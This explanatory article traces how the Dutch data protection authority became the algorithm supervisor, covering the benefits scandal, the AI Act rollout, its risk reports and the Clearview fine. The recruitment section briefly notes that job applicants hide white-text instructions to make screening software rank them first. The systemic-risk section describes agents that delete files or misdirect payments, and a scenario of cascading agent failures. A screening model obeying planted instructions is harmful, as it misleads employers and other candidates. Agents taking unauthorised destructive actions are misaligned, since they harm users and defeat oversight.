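# The Dutch data protection authority as algorithm supervisor under Aleid Wolfsen

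## How the privacy authority became the algorithm supervisor

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, enforces the rules on personal data, meaning any information that can be traced to a person. Since January 2023 it has also been the country's coordinating supervisor for algorithms and artificial intelligence. Aleid Wolfsen chaired the AP from 1 August 2016 to 1 August 2026, when Geert Potjewijd succeeded him. Wolfsen spent much of that decade warning that software was selecting and refusing people without their knowledge. The government eventually agreed in part, and gave the AP the new role and a small budget but no new power to compel anyone.

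The AP's older powers come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as consent, a contract, a statutory duty or a "legitimate interest". The last of these allows use without consent when the organisation's interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. An organisation that collected data for one purpose may not automatically use them for another. Biometric data, such as a numerical code computed from a face, have special protection, and Article 22 restricts automated decision-making, where software alone takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. These rules apply to any algorithm that processes personal data.

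The AP is a legal person separate from the Dutch state. EU treaty law requires an independent supervisor for data protection, so the Dutch parliament cannot abolish it. Wolfsen compared its independence to a judge's in testimony to a parliamentary inquiry in 2023 (Tweede Kamer, the lower house, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). The Crown appoints the chair, who must meet the legal requirements for becoming a judge, on a minister's nomination.

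According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' official biography, *Mr. A. Wolfsen*, Wolfsen worked for the prosecutor's office and the district court in Zwolle from 1979 to 1994, earned a law degree while working there, and later moved to the justice ministry. He was a judge in Amsterdam from 1998 to 2001 and then vice-president of the Haarlem court. From 2002 to 2008 he was a member of parliament for the Labour Party (PvdA), where his subjects included justice, and he was mayor of Utrecht until 2014.

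When Wolfsen arrived at the AP, he found about 75 posts, much expertise and, as he told the inquiry, a kind of powerlessness. Ministries listened politely to the authority's advice and then did little with it. The AP could hardly impose fines either, because between 2016 and 2018 it could fine only for intent or gross negligence and usually had to warn the offender first. The GDPR lowered that threshold to ordinary blame.

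### The benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays out childcare benefit, a state contribution to the cost of day care. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, as DutchNews.nl recalled in *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog*. The first victims to appear before the inquiry had been made to pay €125,000.

The tax authority used a risk classification model to pick out applications for extra checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Applicants do not need Dutch nationality to receive the benefit, so the distinction had no objective justification, and Wolfsen called it discrimination.

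Testifying under oath on 5 October 2023, Wolfsen also gave an unflattering account of the AP's own part. The investigation began with a woman who contacted the AP in 2017 because she suspected, but could not prove, that her second nationality was drawing the tax authority's attention. The AP first answered that there was nothing there. The tax authority told the AP that it did not hold second nationalities and so could not be using them, though Wolfsen no longer remembered whether this came before or after the AP's answer. The woman was unhappy with how the AP had handled her case, and an experienced employee told Wolfsen that something felt wrong. By then the National Ombudsman had also investigated. Wolfsen told the employee to investigate further. He said there would have been no investigation if the woman had not come forward.

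The AP's inspectors found that the tax authority's systems still held the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people. Municipalities had recorded it until 2014 and passed it on automatically, and nobody had deleted it. According to Wolfsen, the tax authority did three things wrong: it held data it should not have had, it used nationality in the model, and it used nationality in the searches it ran after receiving a report of fraud.

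The AP's other large investigation of the tax authority, into a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, began with news reports by *Trouw* and RTL in February 2020. Both investigations therefore started with information from outside the AP, from a member of the public in one case and journalists in the other.

Complaints are a poor way to detect unlawful data processing. According to figures Wolfsen had looked up, the AP received fewer than 200 complaints about the tax authority, the municipalities and the main benefit agencies combined from 2017 to 2023, and 47 of them concerned the tax authority. He explained that people notice when their car is gone, but not when their data is processed unlawfully. A supervisor therefore has to investigate on its own initiative. Asked whether the AP had done enough of that, he answered "utterly insufficient".

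Wolfsen also raised a problem for the courts, which he called laundering discrimination. If an official does not know why the computer selected a file, the citizen, the appeals committee and the judge cannot test the reason.

### From a request to a department

The AP had put itself forward more than three years before that hearing. On 17 February 2020, while the scandal was still unfolding, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said in *Monitoring algorithms* (2020) that supervising algorithms that use personal data was already part of its job. It argued that the GDPR already provided the necessary tools. Before deploying such an algorithm, an organisation must usually carry out an impact assessment that explains why it needs both the data and the algorithm. If it cannot reduce the risks enough, it must consult the AP before deploying the algorithm. Veerkamp (2020), in *AP wil toezicht houden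 op algoritmes*, reported the statement as a bid by the AP to check self-learning algorithms itself.

In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners found no legal gaps in the existing supervisors' powers over government algorithms and advised against a separate body for the time being. The interior ministry acknowledged that advice in the founding document of the new supervisory role, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), but said the need to regulate algorithms had grown since then.

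The main change was political. *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht* (Nas and Ouburg, 2022), a paper for the ministry, described the decision as a direct result of the public commotion over the benefits scandal and the many parliamentary motions that followed. The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 promised checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, with an "algorithm supervisor" to oversee them. The AP would receive €1 million for this in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026.

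Nas and Ouburg worked for the consultancy Privacy Company, and the paper's lead author had earlier spent twelve years at the AP. They estimated that €1 million would pay for about 6.5 full-time staff. Those few people would join a field of at least 22 existing supervisors. The paper set out four ways to spend the first year:

- supporting the other supervisors and improving cooperation between them
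- opening a desk for questions, complaints and tips
- building up expertise through training and internships
- publishing a website with a database of Dutch cases

Participants in four expert sessions in November 2022 favoured cooperation. They saw little use in another complaints desk when citizens already faced a "jungle" of them, and there was little support for expensive new databases. Many also thought no single body could supervise all algorithms, since judging a medical system takes medical knowledge and judging a trading system takes knowledge of markets. The ministry followed this advice almost entirely. Nas and Ouburg had said that the money would not visibly improve supervision in the first year, because it would go into knowledge and cooperation.

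The AP created a new unit for the work, the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA). The arrangement is a little odd for an independent authority, because the interior ministry acts as the client and the AP as the contractor, while the justice ministry manages the money. The AP's GDPR work, which includes policing those ministries, is separate from this arrangement and received an extra €2.61 million a year for supervising algorithms that use personal data. In 2023 that was more than two and a half times the budget of the new role.

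Wolfsen at first described the role in bolder terms than the agreed task. As DutchNews.nl reported, he told the broadcaster NOS that the AP could see everything and that businesses had no secrets from it. That is true of the AP under the GDPR, but not of the DCA. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, had described the task more modestly, as helping existing supervisors watch for misuse of algorithms without interfering with their work.

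### What the AP can and cannot compel

Members of parliament noticed the difference. In a debate in February 2023, Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, denied that the AP was a watchdog without teeth. She pointed to the €2.75 million fine it had imposed on the tax authority over the benefits data, Computable reported. But this was a GDPR fine, which the AP could have imposed without any coordinating role. A month later the MP Renske Leijten proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023), which stated that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor and would have to function as an "expertise centre".

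Parliament had asked whether the AP had the deciding vote when supervisors disagree about an algorithm. The government gave its fullest answer on 24 May 2023, in the interior ministry's next *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). The AP has no deciding vote, and each supervisor decides how to use its own powers. If a hospital's algorithm processes patient data, both the AP and the health inspectorate may act, and they must agree on who does what.

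| What the AP does | Source of the authority | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|
| Spots and reports risks that cross sectors | Coalition agreement and founding letter | No |
| Brings supervisors together and looks for gaps between them | Coalition agreement and founding letter | No |
| Works towards shared guidance on what the rules require | Coalition agreement and founding letter | No |
| Judges bills that involve personal data | GDPR | No, but see below |
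| Investigates the use of personal data, on site if needed | GDPR and its Dutch implementing act | Yes |
| Halts processing, orders changes under penalty, imposes fines | GDPR and its Dutch implementing act | Yes |

The enforcement powers in the table therefore do not apply to an algorithm that uses no personal data. The DCA may flag such a system in its twice-yearly risk report or alert the supervisor for that sector, and that supervisor then decides whether to act.

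In its first year, the DCA built up a network of contacts, published its first risk report, surveyed other supervisors and advised ministries on new rules, according to the ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* of December 2023. Its budget doubled for 2024, and its new tasks included listing the existing desks where people can complain about an algorithm and checking whether citizens can find them. Experts had again advised it to stick to its existing goals, partly because of its budget.

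The AP reviews more than 100 bills a year, up from about 35 under the old law. Wolfsen told the inquiry that "advice" was too weak a word for these reviews, since the AP judges whether a bill is lawful under EU law. If parliament passes an unlawful bill anyway, the AP can decline to apply it and stop the data processing. He gave the example of a bill on data sharing between police, prosecutors, banks and other bodies. The AP objected three times, a first in his experience, and then advised the upper house not to pass the bill in that form.

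The Council of State, the highest court for appeals against the AP's decisions, also advises the government on bills, and it had found the data-sharing bill acceptable. If the AP halted processing under such a law, the final appeal would go to an institution that had already found the law acceptable. Wolfsen called this uncomfortable, almost a problem of conscience.

### The AI Act and the missing Dutch law

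The AI Act may give the AP what the coordinating role lacks. This EU regulation entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. It sets heavy duties for high-risk uses, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. For others, it sets lighter transparency duties so that people know when they are dealing with AI. These rules apply whether or not a system uses personal data.

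Each member state must appoint its own enforcers. On 20 April 2026, the Dutch cabinet presented its plan in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026) and opened a public consultation on a draft act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*. The draft divides enforcement among ten authorities, according to *Legislative proposal* (de Wijs, 2026). The AP would oversee banned practices, transparency duties and most high-risk uses. The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the digital infrastructure inspectorate, would coordinate supervision jointly with the AP and lead on product safety. Sector supervisors would remain responsible for their own fields, such as finance and health care. Conventus Law noted that the bill adds no national requirements to the European ones.

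Security Management reported that the AP and the RDI welcomed the bill. The financial markets authority (AFM) supported much of it, but in a letter of 11 June 2026 it objected to how the bill divided powers between itself and the central bank, and warned that this would hinder effective supervision (AFM, 2026). As coordinator, the AP will have to handle disagreements like this one.

The cabinet had accepted that the Dutch act would be late. A planning note by the economics ministry's Directie Digitale Economie scheduled the bill to go to the cabinet around the summer of 2026, then to the Council of State for advice, and then to the lower house. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act and its new transparency requirements, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*. On the ministry's timetable, Dutch companies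 would have to meet these requirements before Dutch law settled who enforces them. Until then the AP can still use the GDPR, but only where personal data are involved.

The Dutch legislature has more time on high-risk systems because the EU postponed the duties that apply to them. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). As a result, the AI Act's main safeguards will not apply to systems like the one at the centre of the benefits scandal, which help decide who receives public money, until almost six years after the coalition agreement of December 2021 promised checks on algorithms.

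### Money and people

Wolfsen complained about the AP's staffing, not its powers over personal data. He told the inquiry that the AP could go anywhere and demand anything. An independent study concluded in 2020 that the AP needed to grow from 184 to 470 full-time posts to do its legal tasks properly, according to a report by the AP's board in early 2021. Parliament passed a motion for a higher budget in February 2021. By October 2023 the AP had about 250 posts.

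By then Wolfsen had long been asking for €100 million a year, and at the official launch of the algorithm role he called the AP's staffing far too low, according to Computable. Under oath he repeated the figure, which he said corresponded to 600 to 700 posts. An authority's estimate of its own needs deserves some caution, but Wolfsen, a former MP, said he disliked inflated requests and pointed out that outside firms had helped with the calculations. The backlog he described is harder to discount. The telephone line was open eight hours a week, and people who filed a complaint waited six to nine months before anyone started on it.

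The government's replies mostly did not address the AP's limited capacity. In May 2023 the interior ministry assured parliament that the AP had enough expertise to supervise personal data in algorithms. That may well be right, but expertise does not reduce the AP's backlog or free up inspectors for the unprompted investigations that Wolfsen considered badly neglected.

Potjewijd took over on 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Act's transparency rules became enforceable. In September the national budget set the AP's funding for 2027 at €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. That funding is little more than half of what Wolfsen had asked for, while the AP is preparing to take on the largest share of the work under a new European law.

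## The twice-yearly reports on AI and algorithm risks

The DCA cannot order anyone to change an algorithm, so its influence depends largely on what it publishes. Twice a year it issues a report on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands, known as the RAN after the initials of its Dutch title. The RAN tracks how companies and public bodies use these systems and how that affects people's rights. It covers simple programs with fixed decision rules as well as neural networks.

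The staff collect their material from other supervisors, desk research and conversations with Dutch and international organisations. The sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), warns that their view is still incomplete and that errors are possible. For example, the list of earlier editions misdates the second to December 2024, five months after the third.

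The AP writes the RAN for policymakers and for organisations that use algorithms. Its recommendations are not binding. The cabinet replied to the fourth edition only after a committee of the lower house asked it to.

### Six editions and no seventh

| Edition | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2023 | Law enforcement, payments, social services |
| 2 | December 2023 | Generative AI, the workplace, education |
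| 3 | July 2024 | Information in a democracy, democratic control, random samples |
| 4 | February 2025 | Fundamental rights, chatbot apps, AI literacy |
| 5 | July 2025 | Emotion recognition, algorithm registration |
| 6 | February 2026 | Systemic risks, recruitment |

The first edition stayed close to the concerns behind the benefits scandal. Generative AI (systems that produce text or images) became a main subject in the second. In the third, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), the DCA called on everyone, including ministers and consumers, to be vigilant, and warned that AI was putting pressure on the information that democracies depend on. In the fourth (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), it judged that there was too little progress on technical standards and incident handling.

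The fifth edition came out on 15 July 2025. In it the AP confirmed a plan to open a "regulatory sandbox" in August 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). In such a sandbox, supervisors help developers of AI systems comply with the AI Act. In the sixth edition, dated February 2026, the AP wrote that the sandbox could not start without a Dutch implementing law and funding. The AP presented that edition's findings in March.

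On this schedule, a seventh edition was due in the summer of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The AP did issue a warning on 29 October about AI at debt collection agencies. It had questioned a sample of agencies and found that they use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for information on debtors, including bank details and social media activity. According to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026), the AP saw risks of wrong decisions and discrimination, and board member Katja Mur said that a collection case can have serious consequences for people. The AP wants a human employee involved in every important decision. The inquiry looks separate from the RAN, since neither its timing nor the news coverage connects the two.

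### The scoreboard

The AP opens the sixth edition with a table that rates the country's control of AI in nine areas. The four possible ratings, from best to worst, are "on course", "needs attention", "needs increased attention" and "insufficient progress".

| Area | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on fast-changing technology | Needs increased attention | Needs increased attention |
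| Understanding and control of new risks | Needs increased attention | Needs increased attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Rules and powers for supervision | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Technical standards | Needs increased attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
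| Insight into incidents and their lessons | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk control and auditing | Needs increased attention | Needs increased attention |

The number of areas with the worst rating rose from two to four in half a year. The rating for supervisory powers fell furthest, from the best ("on course") in February 2025 to the worst within a year. The AP rated standards "insufficient progress" in February 2025, raised that rating a step in the summer and then lowered it again. Only the AI ecosystem's rating improved, reflecting new investment and plans for a Dutch "AI factory".

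These ratings are the AP's own judgement. The AP explains each one in a sentence or two but gives no score, threshold or list of indicators. For example, it rates public trust "on course" but calls it fragile in the explanation. The AP also raises the standard every year, because it expects the spread of AI to require ever more control, so a rating can fall even if nothing has got worse.

Some of the bad marks are still easy to check. Developers need technical standards to know how to comply with the AI Act. The AP expected about ten, and only the one for quality management was far enough along to go out for consultation in autumn 2026. The Netherlands had also missed the deadline for setting up supervision under the Act. That is a matter of record, although the AP has an interest in the issue because it wants the supervisory powers and the funding.

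The government keeps a public register of the algorithms that its organisations use. When ministries took stock of their systems for the AI Act, they identified 370. The register held only 199 from ministries and their agencies in the summer of 2025, and 232 at the end of the year. Nobody has matched the two lists system by system, so the real gap could be larger than the difference between these totals.

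Incidents are much harder to assess. The AP believes that many stay hidden, and the trend figures in the sixth edition come from the OECD, which counts news reports. These counts partly reflect what interests journalists. Reports about election interference, for instance, peak around elections.

### Councils and random samples

For the third edition, the DCA studied whether municipal councils can control the algorithms their municipalities use. Officials who carry out social policy have some freedom to judge individual cases. Software increasingly replaces that judgement, which gives its developers a say in public decisions without a mandate from voters. The AP found that several safeguards for democratic control were missing.

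In a position paper based largely on this study, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) said that elected representatives need, among other things, enough civil servants to keep control of the systems, money for regular independent checks, time, and access to outside experts. Above all, representatives need to know which algorithms are in use, because they cannot ask about systems they have not been told about. The AP thought that many of the conclusions also applied to regional and national government. That is plausible, but the research was about municipalities, and national politicians generally have more staff.

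The same edition has a chapter on software that profiles people and selects some of them for a check, as the tax authority's model did with parents. The AP discussed random samples as a safeguard. Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 applications. Its model picks out 1,000 of them, and inspectors find mistakes in 100. Unless the agency also checks a random sample, it can't know how many mistakes it would have found without the model.

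If the agency also checks 1,000 applications drawn at random and finds 50 mistakes, the model has doubled the yield. If it finds 100, the model adds nothing, and the agency has no good reason to burden the people the model selects. A random sample also breaks the feedback loop in which inspectors find more mistakes in the groups they check more often, and a model trained on those results directs them back to the same groups.

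The method has drawbacks. The agency has to check some people whose applications show nothing suspicious, and it needs large samples to assess small groups. A minority that makes up 2% of applicants would supply about 20 people in a sample of 1,000. If one application in 20 contained mistakes, the agency could expect to find only one such application in that group, which is far too few to judge whether the model treats the group fairly.

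### Recruitment

In the sixth edition, the DCA followed a job application from the text of the vacancy to the final ranking of candidates, and also tried an online assessment itself. It invented a sales manager vacancy and three applicants. The applicants took four tests, covering verbal reasoning, numerical reasoning, inductive reasoning and behaviour at work.

Each applicant received a five-page report that described nine character traits and gave one sentence on each reasoning test, with nothing about the job. The employer received 26 pages on the same person, with a verdict on each competence. One applicant read a flattering description of themselves as a lively, sociable networker, while the employer read that this person scored two out of five on "showing understanding" and would probably not reach the desired level.

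The employer also got a list that ranked the candidates by their total score, with no margin of error. One candidate with above-average reasoning skills had a total of 53%. Even the employer could not work out how the tool calculated the total, so it is hard to say whether those two results conflict.

A test of one tool with three invented applicants cannot show how common this is, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the AP did not name the tool. The test also examined only openness. To look for discrimination, a supervisor would have to put large numbers of similar and different profiles through a system, but most suppliers provide access only under a contract with an employer, and some only to employers with more than 1,000 staff.

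The other examples come from the Dutch job market and from published research. Applicants for a bus driver job had to play a game in which they spotted fish and birds before the employer would consider them. A municipality used a game to sort candidates into high, medium and low fit. Anyone who disputed the result had little chance of success, because the supplier maintained that the game measured innate traits and that a second attempt would barely change the score. Some CV filters give weight to the file format or the presence of a LinkedIn link. Applicants have started to respond by hiding instructions in white text for the software to rank them first.

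The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) worries mainly that small biases add up. If members of one group are 10% less likely than others to pass each of five stages, for example, they are about 41% less likely to pass all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The AP did not quantify this effect, which would be smaller if different stages disadvantaged different people.

In April 2026 the AP published a survey by the research firm Invior, which had presented several scenarios to members of the public a year earlier. Only 39% thought algorithms were a likely cause when large companies repeatedly rejected an applicant, while 87% thought algorithms were likely behind targeted advertising, PPC Land reported.

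The survey also found that 37% of respondents did not know they have the right to ask for a human to step in when a computer takes an important decision about them. The questionnaire included an invented right, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real. Invior had invited 10,000 members of a citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. The stated margin of error of 2.5 percentage points does not account for the possibility that people who join online panels know more about computers than others, so the real gap in knowledge may well be wider.

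Nearly one in five respondents had experienced a harmful decision that the organisation could not explain. Only 5% of them, about 14 people, had contacted the AP. That fits Wolfsen's testimony that complaints are a poor way to find unlawful data processing.

### Systemic risks and autonomous agents

The sixth edition also covers systemic risks, which threaten society as a whole. The AP describes how an ordinary, manageable risk grows because systems depend on one another. Many organisations may rely on the same supplier, or many algorithms may follow the same logic. AI systems can also learn from the output of other AI systems, so that small errors accumulate.

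Financial markets provide the clearest example. On 10 October 2025, after trade news from the United States and China, about $7 billion in cryptocurrency value disappeared in 40 minutes, $3.2 billion of it in the first minute. Trading algorithms had reacted to falling prices in the same way, by selling, which pushed prices down further. A similar crash on the New York stock exchange in 2010 ended when an automatic safeguard paused trading.

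The AP concludes from this that much simple software in tightly connected sectors falls outside both the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Act treats a general-purpose AI model as a systemic risk when developers used more than a certain amount of computing power to train it. That definition excludes a simple trading algorithm, even though such an algorithm can cause a crash. The DSA requires an assessment of systemic risks only from very large online platforms.

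AI agents are the newest of the AP's six examples. An agent carries out tasks on its own, such as booking a trip or making a payment. Many were still experimental when the AP wrote the sixth edition. A single agent might delete files or pay the wrong person, but the AP worries more about groups of agents. In one of its scenarios, agents that manage cloud computing all respond to a fault by shifting capacity at the same time. Their reactions reinforce each other, and services fail in several sectors before anyone understands what is happening.

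The AP recommends human approval for critical decisions, built-in stop mechanisms, limits on what each agent may access, and stress tests that simulate chain reactions. This part of the edition is based on scenarios and lessons from banking. It doesn't estimate how likely a chain reaction is, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as a forecast.

### What the government did with the advice

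The cabinet was slow to respond to the fourth edition. The lower house's committee on digital affairs asked for a reply on 23 April 2025. The civil servants' covering note, *Kabinetsreactie op periodiek AP rapport AI/algoritme risico's (RAN4)* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), is dated 14 July, a day before the fifth edition came out. The state secretary sent the reply on 21 August. In it, the ministry thanked the AP for its insights and expressed the continuing commitment of the cabinet, which was by then a caretaker. What happened to the AP's main recommendations is better evidence of their influence.

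The AP wanted a national plan for AI. On 4 July 2025 the cabinet presented a national digitalisation strategy, which strongly promotes the use of AI in government. The AP feared that promoting AI would overshadow using it responsibly, and criticised the lack of attention to people who struggle with digital services.

The government announced compulsory algorithm registration in 2022 but had still not introduced it when the AP wrote the sixth edition. According to the AP, the cabinet missed two chances in the second half of 2025. Parliament had requested a study, which the cabinet concluded by listing what it was already doing. The cabinet also ended a consultation on algorithmic decisions without concrete next steps. The AP urged the next cabinet to put the obligation in its coalition agreement. The new government had already formed by 16 March 2026, when MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation,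 Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reported on the edition.

The voluntary register has grown, and some entries are important, such as a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. But almost 20% of the entries that organisations added or changed between June and December 2025 were for secure email or removing names from documents. Only 15% were for municipal work in social services and care.

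In October 2026 the central government's audit service published two investigations that support the AP's complaint. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the service examined 37 register entries from ten national organisations. The administrative details were nearly always in order, but the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Where organisations had to weigh advantages against disadvantages, they listed almost only advantages.

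The auditors also looked at the government's algorithm framework, a guide to the rules and measures for responsible use. The AP wanted the cabinet to invest in this framework. Six of the eight organisations the auditors examined had barely known it existed. Only three could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR.

A legal duty would probably fill more of the register, as the AP argues, but it would first have to specify whether the developer or the user should register purchased software. The auditors found that this was not always clear, and that half of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering software they had bought.

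Third, the AP asked for faster preparation for the AI Act. The cabinet published its draft law in April 2026, within two months of the sixth edition, though work on it had begun long before. The AP had also pointed out that it still had no funding to prepare for its new tasks in 2026 or to carry them out afterwards. In September the cabinet cut the AP's total budget for the following year. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, although the AP had argued that a pause would make companies feel less urgency. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reported that by August the AP was warning certain organisations not to put off the test they will have to carry out before using high-risk AI. The test becomes compulsory in December 2027.

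The AP has had more success in shaping how politicians talk about new technology. In early 2026 it warned about the security of AI agents such as OpenClaw. When members of parliament asked about such assistants, the government cited that warning and acknowledged that it can become unclear who is responsible for what an agent does (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The recruitment study may have a more concrete result. The AP, as one of the Dutch supervisors under the DSA, announced that in 2026 it would check whether Dutch job sites explain how they choose which vacancies to show each person. The check relies on powers that the DCA does not have in its coordinating role.

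## Enforcement against Clearview AI, Uber and the tax authority

The AP's largest fines have gone to two American companies, Clearview AI and Uber. Clearview ignored the AP and appears to have paid nothing. Uber stopped the practice behind its largest fine but is contesting the fine. The AP also checked the tax authority again in 2026 and still found breaches on most of the points it examined.

### How Clearview works

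Clearview AI is a New York company that sells face searches to police forces and security agencies. Its software copies photos of faces from the public internet, including social media and news sites. An algorithm converts each face into a list of numbers, known as a vector or embedding. Photos of the same person produce similar lists, so the system can match faces by comparing the numbers. When a customer uploads a photo of someone they want to identify, the system returns the closest matches and other data stored with them, such as the web address of each photo.

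Clearview's database held more than 30 billion photos when the AP made its decision, according to the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024). Clearview computes a biometric code in advance for everyone whose face it finds, so a woman in Utrecht whose holiday photo is on a public website may have a code in the database even if no police force ever looks for her.

The AP investigated Clearview on its own initiative and had also received complaints, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Clearview refused to cooperate. The AP had to rely on public information, the findings of other countries' authorities and its own assumptions about the facts, according to PwC Legal's *The Dutch Data Protection Authority strikes again* (2024).

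### The AP's reasoning

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or if it monitors their behaviour there. The AP relied on the second condition in the Clearview case. Clearview keeps adding photos, web addresses and other data, building an archive of a person's appearance and behaviour over time. Customers can use this archive to find out where someone lives, what work they do, whether they have a partner or children, and whether they smoke.

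PwC Legal doubted this step. Profiling people clearly counts as monitoring, but collecting their photos less clearly does, and the AP did not seem to separate the two. The distinction matters because Clearview collects the photos, but it is mostly its customers who use them to look people up.

The GDPR does not apply when police and prosecutors process data to investigate crimes, because other rules cover that work. The AP read this exception strictly and held that it did not protect Clearview, even though the company's customers included police forces. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach* explains that the AP saw Clearview as a private company that builds and maintains the database for itself, before any police force sends it a photo.

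Clearview then needed a legal ground. It had no consent from the people in the photos and no contract with them, which left only legitimate interest. The AP found that Clearview's business consisted entirely of infringing other people's privacy, so its commercial interest could not justify the processing. The effect on those people was also disproportionate. Clearview could follow someone for a lifetime, and nobody who posts a photo expects an unknown American company to turn it into a biometric code. There is a wider dispute about how far a purely commercial interest can count as legitimate, which comes up again in the AP's position on generative AI.

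The biometric codes were unlawful for a separate reason, which is that the GDPR forbids using such data to identify people unless a specific exception applies, and none did. PwC Legal wondered why the AP had examined legitimate interest at all, since the ban on biometric data seemed enough to decide the case. The analysis was useful because it also covers the ordinary photos and web addresses.

The remaining breaches concerned people's ability to find out what Clearview held on them. Its privacy statement was incomplete and unclear, and it made no effort to inform people directly. It left two access requests unanswered and had a policy of not responding to them. PwC Legal had some sympathy for Clearview on the duty to inform, since the GDPR makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. That exception could excuse Clearview from writing to millions of strangers, but not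 from answering people who had written to it themselves.

### The decision

The AP fined Clearview €30.5 million on 16 May 2024 and announced the decision on 3 September. It considered the breaches especially serious because they affected many people, including children, and because Clearview had carried on after authorities in other countries had punished it. The AP also gave Clearview four orders:

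- stop processing people's data without a legal ground, and delete the data it already has
- inform the people concerned
- answer requests for access
- appoint a representative in the EU

If Clearview did not comply, it would owe penalties of up to about €5.1 million on top of the fine. The AP did not fine it for having no EU representative, because Italy and Greece had already done so.

The AP also warned that Dutch organisations may not use Clearview. This ban is probably the easiest part to enforce, because the AP can act directly against those organisations.

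### Clearview's reply and the British case

Clearview replied that it has no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and does nothing that would bring it under the GDPR, The Paypers reported. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024).

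The GDPR has a separate rule for companies that monitor people in a country where they have no office and sell nothing, so the first two points do not settle the matter even if they are true. Clearview's defence therefore depends on whether its work counts as monitoring behaviour, or is at least related to it.

No Dutch court has answered that question, but British judges have considered it at length. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 under nearly identical rules. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview worked for foreign police and security agencies.

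The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. According to the summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Upper Tribunal, 2025), the judges interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly. Automated collection, sorting and storage can be enough if someone may later use the data to profile people, even if no human is watching. The judges added that the law also covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by somebody else, such as its customers. This reasoning largely removes PwC Legal's objection, because the AP would not need to draw a sharp line between Clearview's collecting and its customers' profiling.

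Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025, as the ICO noted in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, set out the three questions before it:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour?
2. If not, is its work related to monitoring by its customers?
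3. If so, does the work still escape the law because the customers are foreign states?

Rijo took these questions from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO, so Clearview might phrase them differently. Privacy International argues that Clearview loses the appeal if the court answers yes to the first question. The AP's decision also depends mainly on that question. Clearview told the court that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

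The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. Its judgment will not bind the AP or any Dutch court, but the appeal concerns the EU's GDPR as well as the British version, so European authorities will read it closely. A win for Clearview would not cancel the Dutch fine, which has been final since 2024.

### A final decision and an unpaid fine

Clearview never objected to the Dutch fine, so it lost its right to appeal and the fine is final. Under Dutch administrative law, a company must usually object to the authority that imposed a fine, within six weeks, before it can challenge the fine in court.

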